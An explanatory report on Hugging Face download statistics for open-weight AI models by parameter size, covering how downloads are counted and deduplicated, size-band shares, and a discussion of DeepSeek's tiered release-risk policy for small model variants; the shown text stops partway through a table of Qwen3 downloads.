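# Which sizes of open AI model are downloaded, modified and run most

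## Open model families and the question of size

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. When someone types a question into a chatbot, a computer combines the text with these numbers through many multiplications and additions to determine which piece of text comes next. Developers give a model's size as its parameter count, with B for billion and T for trillion. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about eight billion parameters.

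A model described as "open" can be downloaded, but the word guarantees little else. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases disclosed how its training data was put together, which the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. Licences also differ, even among one company's models. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify it and use it commercially, whereas Alibaba put its largest open model under its own licence. In *The ATOM Report*, a study of which open language models people adopt, Lambert and Brand (2026) disregard licences and count any model whose weights are on the website Hugging Face. "Open-weight" has the same broad meaning here.

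Hugging Face is a model hub, a website that hosts model files for download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. By December 2026 it held more than three million public models, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026). Each model has its own page. The page for the largest open model from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, has a description, the model files, a discussion board and code snippets for running the model in various programs.

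### Why one family has many sizes

Developers often publish models in families, whose members share a name and usually a design but differ in size. Alibaba's Qwen is the clearest example. Alibaba said it had opened more than 460 Qwen models, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), and Lambert and Brand count 66 in the Qwen3 generation alone. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, is near the bottom of the range. Larger Qwen models have 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a few have hundreds of billions.

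For years Alibaba opened its smaller models and kept its larger "Max" models closed, but on 13 August 2026 it published the weights of a Max model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* from the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology). This model, which raised the top of Alibaba's open range, has 4,800 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-0.5B. In November Alibaba launched the next-generation Qwen4-Max, also with 2.4 trillion parameters, but kept its weights closed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Three weeks later it opened the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B.

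Users want different sizes because large models cost more to run, respond more slowly and need hardware that most people do not have. Hugging Face (2026) reports in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that people on its hub generally use models with hundreds of millions of parameters for search, tagging and document processing, and models in the single-digit billions for coding, reasoning and tasks that mix text with images. Some models are small enough to fit on a handset. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis, even without a phone signal, from such a model.

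Offering a wide range of sizes also helps the developer. Rai describes a cycle in which more adopters build more modified versions, which attract more adopters. But the new models of Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Zhipu, four Chinese rivals of Alibaba, cluster at large sizes, according to an account of a Hugging Face report in 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The account attributes this partly to better compression tools, which now bring large models to local devices sooner and so give a laboratory less reason to start small. Figures for "large models" therefore partly reflect which few companies make them, as well as the models' size.

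### Two kinds of model, and two ways to count parameters

A model hub holds both generative language models and encoder models. Generative language models, such as those behind chatbots, write text. Encoders turn text or images into numbers for search or classification. A company might run all its documents through an encoder, store the resulting lists of numbers, and answer a search by finding the documents whose numbers are closest to those of the query. Encoders tend to be very small and programs download them constantly, so an accurate count by size for the whole hub can differ widely from an accurate count for generative models alone. Lambert and Brand leave encoders out because small specialised models, such as classifiers, can dominate download figures while having little effect on technological progress.

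A model's total parameter count can be larger than the number of parameters it uses for each token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. A conventional ("dense") model uses every parameter to produce each token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. Its designers divide much of the network into blocks, called experts, and add a small component that selects a few for each token. The open 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen has 512 experts. For each token, it uses ten selected experts plus one that is always on, and about 95 billion parameters are active, according to 腾讯科技. Its full name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, includes both its total size (2.4T) and its active size (95B).

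Total size determines how much a user has to store and load, while active size matters more for how much computation each token takes. Qwen4-35B-A3B, with 35B parameters in total and about 3B active, takes up as much space as a mid-sized model but needs roughly as much computation per token as a small one. Lambert and Brand sort models by total size, which puts DeepSeek-R1 (671B total, 37B active) among the very largest. The size bands below also use total size. The last column gives Lambert and Brand's finer categories, which nest inside the three bands.

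| Band | Total parameters | Qwen examples | Finer categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | under 10B | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B | under 1B, 1–5B, 7–9B |
| Medium | 10B to 100B | Qwen3-32B, Qwen4-35B-A3B | 10–50B, 50–100B |
| Large | over 100B | Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 100–250B, over 250B |

These size boundaries are conventions, and other writers set them differently. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) correctly presents a 27B model as the smaller, more hardware-efficient version of the Max model, though 27B falls in the medium band here. Where a source has its own boundary for "small", this report gives that boundary with the source's figures. A "flagship" is the most capable model in a developer's open family, which is usually but not necessarily the biggest, so the term differs slightly from "large".

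### What people make from a released model

A derivative model is a model made from another, called its base model. There are four common ways to make a derivative model.

Fine-tuning is training an existing model further on new data to change what it does. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on worked answers from its own much larger R1 model. The result, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a Qwen derivative released under DeepSeek's name.

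An adapter has a similar effect but takes less computation to train. The user leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small added set, often of a type called LoRA. A law firm could train an adapter on its own contracts and load it alongside a Qwen model when it wanted drafts in its house style.

Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, for instance by averaging a version tuned for coding with a version tuned for conversation.

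Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which reduces the memory a model needs but usually lowers its quality somewhat. Developers quantize their own models, as Qwen did when it published an eight-bit version of Qwen4-35B-A3B, labeled FP8. Outsiders quantize models on a far larger scale. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that ranks Unsloth, a community account for quantized and ready-to-tune versions, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub. Many quantized models for personal computers use the GGUF file format.

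A quantized copy may not deserve to count as a new model, since its maker has repackaged the original without training it further. Lambert and Brand exclude GGUF re-uploads from their derivative counts for this reason, and they identify the remaining derivatives from a tag on the hub page that names the parent model. The totals depend heavily on how derivatives are counted. In spring 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag.

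### The assumption about small variants

Within a family, small models usually do worse than large ones on tests of ability. This can easily lead to the assumption that small models are also less dangerous, so developers can release them with less scrutiny than the flagship. Usage data can help test that assumption.

DeepSeek made a similar assumption in a risk policy it published on 3 December 2026. The policy sorts each new model into one of three tiers in each of four fields: cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The Chinese news site 观察者网 described the tiers in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). A model is L1 if it performs below the strongest existing open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release its weights after a routine evaluation. A model is L2 if it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier, and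 it needs a further analysis against fixed "red lines". A model is L3 if it is at or beyond the frontier, and DeepSeek withholds its weights unless that analysis shows an adequate margin of safety. An internal ethics committee must also approve the release of L2 and L3 models, as 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The day after publication, 观察者网 found that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website and worked from copies that readers had saved, so the policy's current status is unclear.

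The tiers are based on capability rather than parameter count, but in practice they would sort most families by size. Suppose Alibaba had followed the same rule in August 2026, when it planned to open Qwen3.8-27B together with the 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship. Once the flagship was public, the 27B model would have counted as L1 in every field where the flagship outscored it, which is probably all of them. Such a rule is based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a stronger model is already free to download, a weaker one seems to add little risk.

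That is a reasonable argument, and "less scrutiny" can still include some testing. DeepSeek's policy requires tests in all four fields for every model headed for open release, with the protections of its hosted service switched off. Still, the argument is about what one copy of a model can do. 刘 notes that DeepSeek itself thinks risk also depends on a model's behavioural tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which people deploy it. The red-line analysis covers the deployment setting, but it starts only at L2. As 观察者网 describes it, the L1 test does not depend on how many people will copy the model or how they will modify it.

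Alibaba recently kept Qwen4-Max closed and released a 35B model openly, which also fits the assumption. This is weak evidence that Alibaba holds the assumption, because a company that wanted to sell access to its best model would do the same.

### Copying, modifying and running

Usage data bears on the assumption because a developer loses much of its control over a model when it releases the weights. On a hosted service, the company can filter requests, close accounts and replace a faulty model overnight. It can't do this for copies that run on other people's machines. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes a similar distinction in DeepSeek's approvals, where clearance for the hosted service does not carry over to the open weights. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a small open model a year after release, the developer can take down the hub page but can't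 remove the copies people have already downloaded, so it has to scrutinize the model before release.

Modification also weakens the assumption, because the model people use may not be the one the developer tested. Hugging Face states that fine-tuning for a particular task often narrows the gap between small and frontier models quickly. The company has a commercial interest in open models and gives no measurements to support the claim, but if it is true for even a few dangerous tasks, a small model's low score at release is weak evidence that its modified versions are safe.

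Usage figures show how far a model has spread, but a widely downloaded model can be harmless. Judging risk also requires evidence of what the model can do and what people have done with it.

"Most used" can also mean several things, and different measures favor different sizes. Small models lead in downloads by a wide margin, though a downloaded model may never be used for a task. For example, an automatic software test can download the same 0.6B model every night, check that it loads and delete it.

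Which sizes people modify most is a separate question because it depends on who has the hardware and a reason to train. A single download can lead to dozens of modified versions, while millions of others lead to none.

Download counts are a poor guide to which sizes people run most and how much text those models process. Someone who downloads a model once and uses it on a laptop every day for a year is counted the same as someone who never opens the file. The gap between downloads and use can be much wider for hosted models, because a single company may download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Lambert and Brand give the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309B model that Xiaomi released in December 2025. By January it was handling 27.2% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hosted models, but its downloads from Hugging Face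 were not comparably high.

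## How a download is counted

Hugging Face adds one to a model's download count each time a program requests a particular file, whether a person or a timer started the program. This rule is in *Models Download Stats*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation.

### From a request to a published number

When a programmer loads Qwen3-8B with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, the library requests several files from the hub. These include config.json, a small text file that describes the model's design, and the weights, which the developer has split among several large files. Hugging Face counts only requests for designated "query files". The default query file is config.json, so this download adds one to the counter. If the hub counted every file, it would record the same download several times, and it would inflate the counts of the biggest models most because they have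 the most weight files.

Hugging Face counts two kinds of request as downloads. A GET request retrieves a file's contents. A HEAD request retrieves only information about the file, such as its size, and a library can use one to check whether the copy on the user's disk is still current. Loading Qwen3-8B again the next morning may therefore count as a second download, even though the weights are already on the disk.

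In the forum thread *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user, jodiak, asked why a private model that nobody had used showed about 11 downloads. A Hugging Face employee replied that loading a model raised the download count, and that the hub's own hosted service loaded models in the background.

The query file depends on the software library. For NeMo, an Nvidia toolkit, Hugging Face counts every file with the .nemo extension. For Diffusers, an image-generation library, it counts an index file and any weight files at the top level of the model's folder, but not those in subfolders. Hugging Face also counts every GGUF file. Most people download one GGUF file and are counted once, but someone who downloads a folder with ten quantized versions of a model is counted ten times.

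A model's download count stays at zero if its folder has no recognized query file or the user's software never requests that file, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero*. A library's developers can fix this by submitting their own rule to a public code file, so counting can change for one library's models while the general rule stays the same.

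It is safer to compare download counts for models that load through the same library, such as Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B, because the same counting rule applies to both. An original model and its GGUF copies are counted under different rules. *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman, 2026) covers the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. Transformers accounted for 55.4% of their downloads and Sentence Transformers, a library for encoders, for another 26.8%. Friedman warns that the different counting rules make these shares uncertain.

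Hugging Face publishes two download totals for each model, one for the last 30 days and one for all time, and people confuse them. In the forum thread *Model download statistics*, an academic who was collecting daily figures asked why the count for a small OpenAI speech model had fallen. The figure probably covered only the last 30 days. Such a count falls whenever the day leaving the window had more downloads than the day entering it. The choice of total affects comparisons by size because an all-time total favors models that have been available for years, which tend to be small.

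### When the all-time total falls

Some all-time download totals fell in June 2026, which should never happen to a cumulative count. The forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) gives daily figures for three models from 8 to 13 June. Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 19.7 million downloads to 18.0 million, or 8.6%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 3.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.4%. One participant, apparently a Hugging Face employee, replied that this was a known issue that the team was working on, but didn't give a cause. Another suggested possible causes, including the removal of bot traffic, a correction to old data and a fault in the statistics software.

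Download counts for many language models reportedly fell again in October 2026, this time by about 30%. It is unclear whether Hugging Face changed its counting rule, corrected earlier totals or had another fault. Totals fell in June without an announced rule change, so the October drop alone is weak evidence that the rule changed. It is also weak evidence that people lost interest in the models.

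Anyone who measures growth by subtracting an earlier total from a later one has to allow for such revisions. If a model's total falls from 10 million to 7 million in a month, subtraction gives minus 3 million downloads, which is impossible, and the true figure is unknown. Lambert and Brand have used this method since August 2025. Their published series ends in March 2026, before either drop, but both would affect an extension of it. The revisions could also distort comparisons by size, since the June drops ranged from 3.6% to 10.4% among just three models.

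### What inflates the counts

The most downloaded model in Friedman's sample was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder, with 255.4 million downloads in 30 days, or about 100 per second. People choosing a model by hand could not produce that many downloads, so most must come from programs.

Some downloads come from automated tests. Software projects commonly run tests whenever a programmer proposes a change to the code, often on a fresh machine with no stored files. If a test needs a model, the machine has to download it again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, whose tests download OPT-125M. This old model has 125 million parameters and hardly anyone uses it for real work, but it suits a test because it is small and loads quickly.

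Testers have good reason to use the smallest model that suits the test. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the counts of small models in particular. Lambert and Brand add that the effect may be stronger for models with unusual designs, because testing a small model can replace testing every larger one with the same design. If Qwen publishes a new design in five sizes, testers need only the smallest to check whether a program can run it.

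Ordinary use also produces repeated downloads. A company may start a new server each time its traffic rises and have each server fetch the model. A researcher may restart a script twenty times in an afternoon. These requests reflect use, but their number depends on how each user set up the software, so two users who do the same amount of work can make very different numbers of requests.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, are a newer source of downloads. Hugging Face has logged tens of millions of requests from agents such as Claude Code and Codex, including searches, uploads and other activity as well as downloads. Friedman's 3,000 models had 2.81 billion downloads in a single month, so the identified agents can account for only a small part of them. Agents may contribute more than this, because Hugging Face identifies them by a label that its own library attaches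 to requests, and requests made with other tools would lack it.

Download counts are occasionally so high that users doubt them. In *Report*, on an audio model's page, llama-anon asked whether 758 million downloads in a month pointed to a fault in the counter.

### What deflates the counts

A hosting company that serves millions of people from one stored copy of a model adds only one download to the count. Lambert and Brand note that cloud platforms also store copies of popular models, so their customers may never download from Hugging Face.

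Some downloads happen on other hubs, mainly Alibaba's ModelScope. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) points out that Hugging Face is not accessible in China, so its counter misses much of the use of Chinese models there. This probably lowers the figures for every size of Qwen and DeepSeek model, and there is no obvious way to tell which sizes are undercounted most.

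A model's download count also excludes repackaged copies, so downloading a quantized copy of Qwen3-8B from another account does not increase the original's count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 to a single account that prepares models for LM Studio, a program for running them on personal computers. A tally limited to developers' own pages would miss all of these downloads.

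Automated tests mostly raise the counts of small models, and hosting from stored copies mostly lowers the counts of large ones, since few people can run a large model themselves. Both errors make small models look more used, relative to large ones, than they are. Repackaging has the opposite effect, because repackaged copies are especially common for small, popular models, according to Lambert and Brand. It is probably the weaker effect across the whole hub, where the copies have their own counters, but it could matter a good deal in a study that looks only at original releases.

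### Correcting for repetition and age

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records when they wrote *Economies of Open Intelligence*, and they corrected the counts in three steps.

Longpre and colleagues first removed repeated requests. The revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. A test server that fetches Qwen3-0.6B 500 times a day counts once each day, or 365 times over a year. Someone who tries five sizes of Qwen in one day counts once for each size, so the sizes can still be compared. The researchers deliberately kept repeat downloads on different days because they regard them as often the best available sign of continuing use, though a nightly automated test produces the same pattern.

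The download count depends heavily on how a "user" is defined. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, which describes the statistics that organizations can get about their own models, lists an export of individual requests that identifies signed-in users by a scrambled account number and everyone else by a scrambled IP address. If the internal count works the same way, an office of 200 people who share one IP address could register as one user, while a test system that gets a new address for each run could register as hundreds. Deduplication would then remove only part of the automated traffic.

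The public counter lacks this correction. Hugging Face states that even the figures it gives publishers are not deduplicated by user, and it sells the detailed export only as an add-on to its top plan. Alibaba could buy the export and count the separate users of each Qwen size, but outsiders could not. For datasets, by contrast, the hub counts all the files that one IP address takes from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*.

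In the second step, Longpre and colleagues dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models, but those accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The step therefore hardly affects download totals, but it does affect any count of models by size.

A year later, 腾讯科技 relayed Hugging Face's finding that 85.6% of about 2.96 million public models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. That leaves about 426,000 models with 200 or more, half as many as Longpre and colleagues found. This is puzzling because lifetime totals should only grow, and a deduplicated count should put fewer models over the threshold than a raw one. Deletions might explain some of the gap, but the downloads were probably counted differently.

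Third, Longpre and colleagues applied a one-year rolling window, counting a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. OPT-125M dates from 2022, so a test that downloads it in 2025 is not counted. They reason that after a year most users have moved to better models, and that automatic processes account for many of the remaining downloads.

The window excludes some real use along with the tests, such as a company's daily use of a two-year-old 8B model. The revised *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeats the analysis with no window and with a six-month one. Without a window, old encoders took up a disproportionate share of downloads in the later years. With either the one-year or the six-month window, downloads spread out among more developers and then became more concentrated again in 2025. This supports the paper's conclusions about concentration, but it does not show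 that shares by model size would be equally stable. They may be less stable, because the old models that the window removes are mostly small.

The study covers only models that were public when the researchers collected their data. If a developer withdrew a popular model before then, its whole history is missing, and none of the steps recovers it.

### Removing spikes

Lambert and Brand track only generative language models, about 1,500 of them. For November 2023 to 10 July 2025, they obtained historical figures from Hugging Face and removed outliers with a rule based on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values.

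Such a rule usually flags any day whose downloads exceed the upper quartile by more than a set multiple of the interquartile range. Suppose a model gets between 10,000 and 14,000 downloads on half of all days, fewer on a quarter of days and more on the remaining quarter. The interquartile range is then 4,000. Lambert and Brand's multiplier of 2.5 gives a margin of 10,000 above the upper quartile of 14,000, so any day above 24,000 is an outlier. A day with 90,000 downloads, perhaps because of a faulty script, would therefore be flagged.

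This catches sudden spikes but not steady repetition. If a test fetches a model 9,000 times every day, those downloads are part of the normal range. Deduplication would cut them sharply if they came from a few users, but it would leave a spike that came from 80,000 different addresses. Neither study applies both methods.

Lambert and Brand also change their method in August 2025. From then on, they add monthly increases from their own daily record of the public counter and no longer remove outliers. A jump in a small model's downloads after that date could be a spike of the kind they would previously have removed.

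The paper defines a download as any request to the place where the hub stores model files. This definition is looser than Hugging Face's and, read literally, would count every weight file. But the paper's numbers come from Hugging Face's own totals, so the narrower rule must apply.

### Forty-five billion or two billion

Deduplication greatly reduces the download count. The public all-time counters of every model on the hub added up to 45.4 billion on 1 October 2025, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*. That is a little over 20 times the deduplicated count from Longpre and colleagues, which is 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025.

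| Source | Models | Period | Downloads | Repeats removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* | Whole hub | All time to 1 October 2025 | 45.4 billion | No |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | 851,000 with at least 200 downloads | June 2020 to August 2025 | 2.2 billion | Yes |
| Friedman | 3,000 most downloaded | 30 days to 9 July 2026 | 2.81 billion | No |
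| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 2.04 billion | No, but outliers removed to July 2025 |

The two end dates differ by a month or two, but subtracting two months of downloads from the raw total, at the rate Friedman found in July 2026, still leaves a ratio of about 18 to 1. The 200-download threshold removed only 2.4% of downloads. Nearly all of the difference must therefore come from counting each user once a day.

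Many of the removed requests came from people who loaded the same model several times in a day's work, so it would be wrong to call 19 out of 20 downloads fake. The ratio is an average over the whole hub, so dividing a particular model's count by 20 would also be wrong. The ratio is probably much higher for a model used in thousands of test systems than for one that a few hundred laboratories run.

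*Economies of Open Intelligence* also refers to 1.7 billion "unique, cumulative downloads" on the hub, which would make the ratio of raw to deduplicated downloads about 27 to 1. The paper does not explain why this differs from the 2.2 billion figure, and both remain in the revised version. The 200-download threshold can't be the reason, because the 1.7 billion figure appears to cover the whole hub and the 2.2 billion figure only the 851,000 models above the threshold, which should have made the 2.2 billion figure the smaller of the two. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier draft with less data, but that is a guess. The 2.2 billion figure is better to use because the paper states which models and dates it covers. With either figure, the raw count is more than 20 times the deduplicated one.

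The project's online dashboard uses Hugging Face's public counts, which Longpre and colleagues describe as less precise than the deduplicated data in the paper. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table from the project in which 30.8 million downloads of French models make up 0.5% of the total for 2025. That implies about six billion downloads that year, nearly three times the paper's five-year total, so the table almost certainly shows raw counts. The dataset released with *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers weekly downloads only from February 2025, so outsiders can't use it to reconstruct the earlier history.

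### Which models have 49.6% of downloads

Hugging Face's Spring 2026 report repeats a figure from the same paper incorrectly. It states that the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of all models, account for 49.6% of downloads, but Longpre and colleagues give that percentage for a different and much larger group.

The sample combines the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks between June 2020 and August 2025. Many models made the list repeatedly and others only once, so the sample contains 2,875 different models. They account for 49.6% of downloads and about 0.15% of the models on the hub at the time. The group is roughly fourteen times as large as the one in Hugging Face's report.

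Downloads are highly concentrated even after deduplication, but more so in the raw counts. The 1,000 most downloaded models had 77.9% of all raw downloads in October 2025, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*. After deduplication, a group nearly three times as large has less than half of all downloads. The groups do not match exactly, but a gap this wide suggests that repeated requests go disproportionately to the most popular models and that raw counts exaggerate their lead.

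## Download shares by model size

Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for more than four-fifths of all downloads from Hugging Face, but most of them do not generate text. Among generative language models, the most downloaded sizes are 1B to 9B parameters. Models over 100B account for about 8% of downloads in this group, compared with 1% of all Hugging Face downloads.

### The whole hub

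*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* gives the most detailed breakdown by size. The 50 publishers it covers had 72,423 models on 1 October 2025. These were 3.41% of the models on Hugging Face but accounted for 80.22% of downloads.

The researchers estimated each model's size from its safetensors file, a common format for storing weights. If one of the 1,000 most downloaded models had no such file, they looked up its size by hand on the model's page or in the paper that described it. The models with size estimates accounted for 96.94% of the 50 publishers' downloads.

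The study gives cumulative shares, such as 86.33% for everything under 500 million parameters. Subtracting each share from the next gives the share of each size range:

| Parameters | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| Under 100 million | 40.17% |
| 100 to 200 million | 29.66% |
| 200 to 500 million | 16.50% |
| 500 million to 1 billion | 6.15% |
| 1 billion or more | 7.52% |

Models under 1B parameters accounted for 92.48% of the downloads, and most of these models were far smaller than that. Qwen3-0.6B, one of Alibaba's smallest language models, is larger than the models behind 86% of these downloads.

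Hugging Face's summer 2026 report has a lower figure. According to 腾讯科技's account, models under 1B had 83% of all-time downloads and models over 100B had 1%, leaving 16% for those in between. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, these shares cover only models whose pages declare a parameter count, and models over 70B had 3% of downloads in 2026.

The share of downloads going to models under 1B may not have fallen in the ten months between the October study (92.48%) and the summer figure (83%). The October study had sizes only for models with 77.76% of the hub's total downloads. Models under 1B therefore had at least 72% of the total (92.48% of 77.76%), and at most 94% if every download of unknown size was of a small model. The summer figure is within this range.

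The summer figure also leaves out models that don't declare a size, whereas the October researchers looked up missing sizes. This could lower the summer figure, because old uploads are probably more likely to lack a declared size and old models tend to be small.

The 1% share is for models over 100B and the 3% share is for models over 70B, so the two figures don't show that large models tripled their share. Meta's popular 70B Llama models, which have slightly more than 70 billion parameters, can count toward the 3% but not the 1%. Some of the difference may still be real growth, because the figures cover different periods and the all-time total includes years in which developers released very few large open models.

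### Why encoders dominate the count

In the October study, text encoders made up more than 45% of downloads. Text decoders, the type of model behind chatbots, made up 9.5%, or about 3.5 billion downloads. Another 3% were encoder-decoders, which read a whole text before writing a new one and are common in translation.

If nearly all text encoders have fewer than a billion parameters, they make up about half of the downloads in that range. Image models had another 21.2% of all downloads, and audio models had 15.1%. The most downloaded image model was OpenAI's CLIP, which turns pictures and captions into numbers that a program can compare. The second most downloaded model on the hub, from MIT, classifies sounds, and the seventh detects sexually explicit images.

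The most downloaded model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a text encoder with about 23 million parameters. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, lists 1.55 billion downloads of it in seven months. That is about 221 million a month, close to Friedman's 30-day count.

This encoder had 9.1% of all downloads in Friedman's sample, while all models over 70B together had 3% of downloads in 2026. The samples differ, but the encoder probably had two or three times as many downloads as those large models combined.

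Encoders also account for many of the downloads of companies better known for their language models. In the October study, BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, and its relatives ALBERT and T5 made up 74% of Google's downloads. The encoder RoBERTa made up 48.3% of Meta's downloads, compared with 9% for the Llama language models.

Encoders still led a year later. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an article from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, credits each download to whoever made the original base model. In September 2026, the most downloads (258 million) went to nreimers, the account of Nils Reimers, whose work led to the Sentence Transformers encoders. Google followed with 199 million, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also known for its encoders, had 168 million.

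TheCUBE Research attributes the 83% share to the economics and physical limits of running models. Those are good reasons to choose a small language model over a large one, but they explain only part of the 83%. For example, a programmer who wants to search a million documents by meaning chooses an encoder because it suits the task, probably without ever considering a 235B chatbot.

In the October study, models under 100 million parameters from American publishers had 7.05 billion downloads, those from European publishers had 5.3 billion, and those from Chinese publishers had only 130 million. Among small language models, however, Alibaba's Qwen models are well ahead of all others.

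The whole-hub share is therefore poor evidence of which size of model people choose to write text. It is also poor evidence about the risk of small language models, because most of the 83% consists of models that could not write a phishing email. Some of them could contribute to other harms, such as surveillance, but developers would need different tests to find those risks.

### Generative language models alone

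Lambert and Brand avoid this problem by leaving out encoders. In their count, which includes language models that also take images as input, the 7–9B range has 33.8% of downloads. The 1–5B range is close behind, and models under 10B together have about 75%.

Of the seven size ranges, 7–9B is separate from the rest of 1–10B because it contains many popular models, including Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. The 32B and 70B sizes, which have been standard for years because they suit common hardware, fall into separate ranges.

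The size ranges are uneven, so their ranking means little. The 7–9B range covers three common sizes, while the 10–50B range covers dozens of possible ones. The labels also leave gaps, and the paper doesn't state where a 6B model would go. Google's gemma-3-1b-it is in the under-1B list despite its name, presumably because its exact parameter count is just below a billion.

Lambert and Brand sort mixture-of-experts models by total size without arguing for it at length, and they leave a finer analysis to future work. Total size suits a study of downloads because anyone who downloads such a model has to store all of it.

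The paper also lists the ten most downloaded models in each range on 23 May 2026. Adding up each list gives a rough distribution that anyone can check:

| Size | Most downloaded model | Top ten combined | Share of all seven lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B (108M) | 299M | 12.7% |
| 1–5B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8M) | 844M | 35.9% |
| 7–9B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152.4M) | 650M | 27.6% |
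| 10–50B | gpt-oss-20b (68.3M) | 276M | 11.7% |
| 50–100B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (21.6M) | 87M | 3.7% |
| 100–250B | gpt-oss-120b (37.8M) | 78M | 3.3% |
| Over 250B | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8M) | 119M | 5.1% |

In this table, M stands for millions of downloads. The seventy models had about 2.35 billion downloads in total. Small models (under 10B parameters) had 76% of them, medium models had 15% and large models (over 100B) had 8%.

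Large models' 8% share of text decoder downloads is compatible with their 1% share of downloads across the whole hub. If text decoders get 9.5% of all downloads and large models get 8% of those, large text decoders get about 0.8% of the total. The dates and samples don't match exactly, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the two shares differ mostly because the whole-hub figure includes encoders.

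### How far to trust the top-ten lists

The lists leave out more than 1,400 of the tracked models, whose combined downloads are hard to estimate. Lambert and Brand give two totals for the period up to March 2026, 2.04 billion and "over 3 billion", without explaining the difference. At February's pace of about 225 million a month, either total would have grown by roughly 600 million by 23 May. The seventy listed models would then account for about 90% of all tracked downloads if the lower total is right, and no more than about 65% if the higher one is.

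In the lists, 1–5B is ahead of 7–9B, whereas 7–9B leads in the full count. Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that can read images, is enough to explain the difference. Without it, the 1–5B total in the lists would drop from 844 million downloads to 638 million, just below the 650 million for 7–9B. The model came out in October 2025, after Lambert and Brand had stopped removing outliers, so any spike in its downloads is still in the total.

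The share for all models under 10B is much more stable. It falls only from 76% to 74% without Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, and the full count gives about 75%. These figures reasonably support the claim that about three-quarters of language-model downloads are of small models, but not a ranking of the sizes within that group.

Top-ten lists also exaggerate the lead of the most popular families. DeepSeek has 60% of the downloads in the list for models over 250B, but 47% of all tracked downloads in that range. Qwen has 65% of the downloads in the three lists for models under 10B, compared with 44% in the full count. Some of this difference may be because the lists are more recent than the full count and Qwen was growing quickly.

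Both the lists and the full count mainly cover developers' own releases. The Stochastic Parrot found that in September 2026, 38% of downloads of Qwen and its derivatives came from pages of accounts other than the developer's, compared with 70% for Mistral and 8% for OpenAI. If those downloads are mostly of models that fit on a personal computer, the lists understate the share of small and medium models relative to large ones.

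### One generation in seven sizes

The lists also allow a comparison within a single generation. Alibaba released the main Qwen3 models together in April 2025, and seven of them made the top ten for their size:

| Model | Downloads by 23 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 108M |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.4M |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3M |
| Qwen3-8B | 63M |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1M |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.1M |
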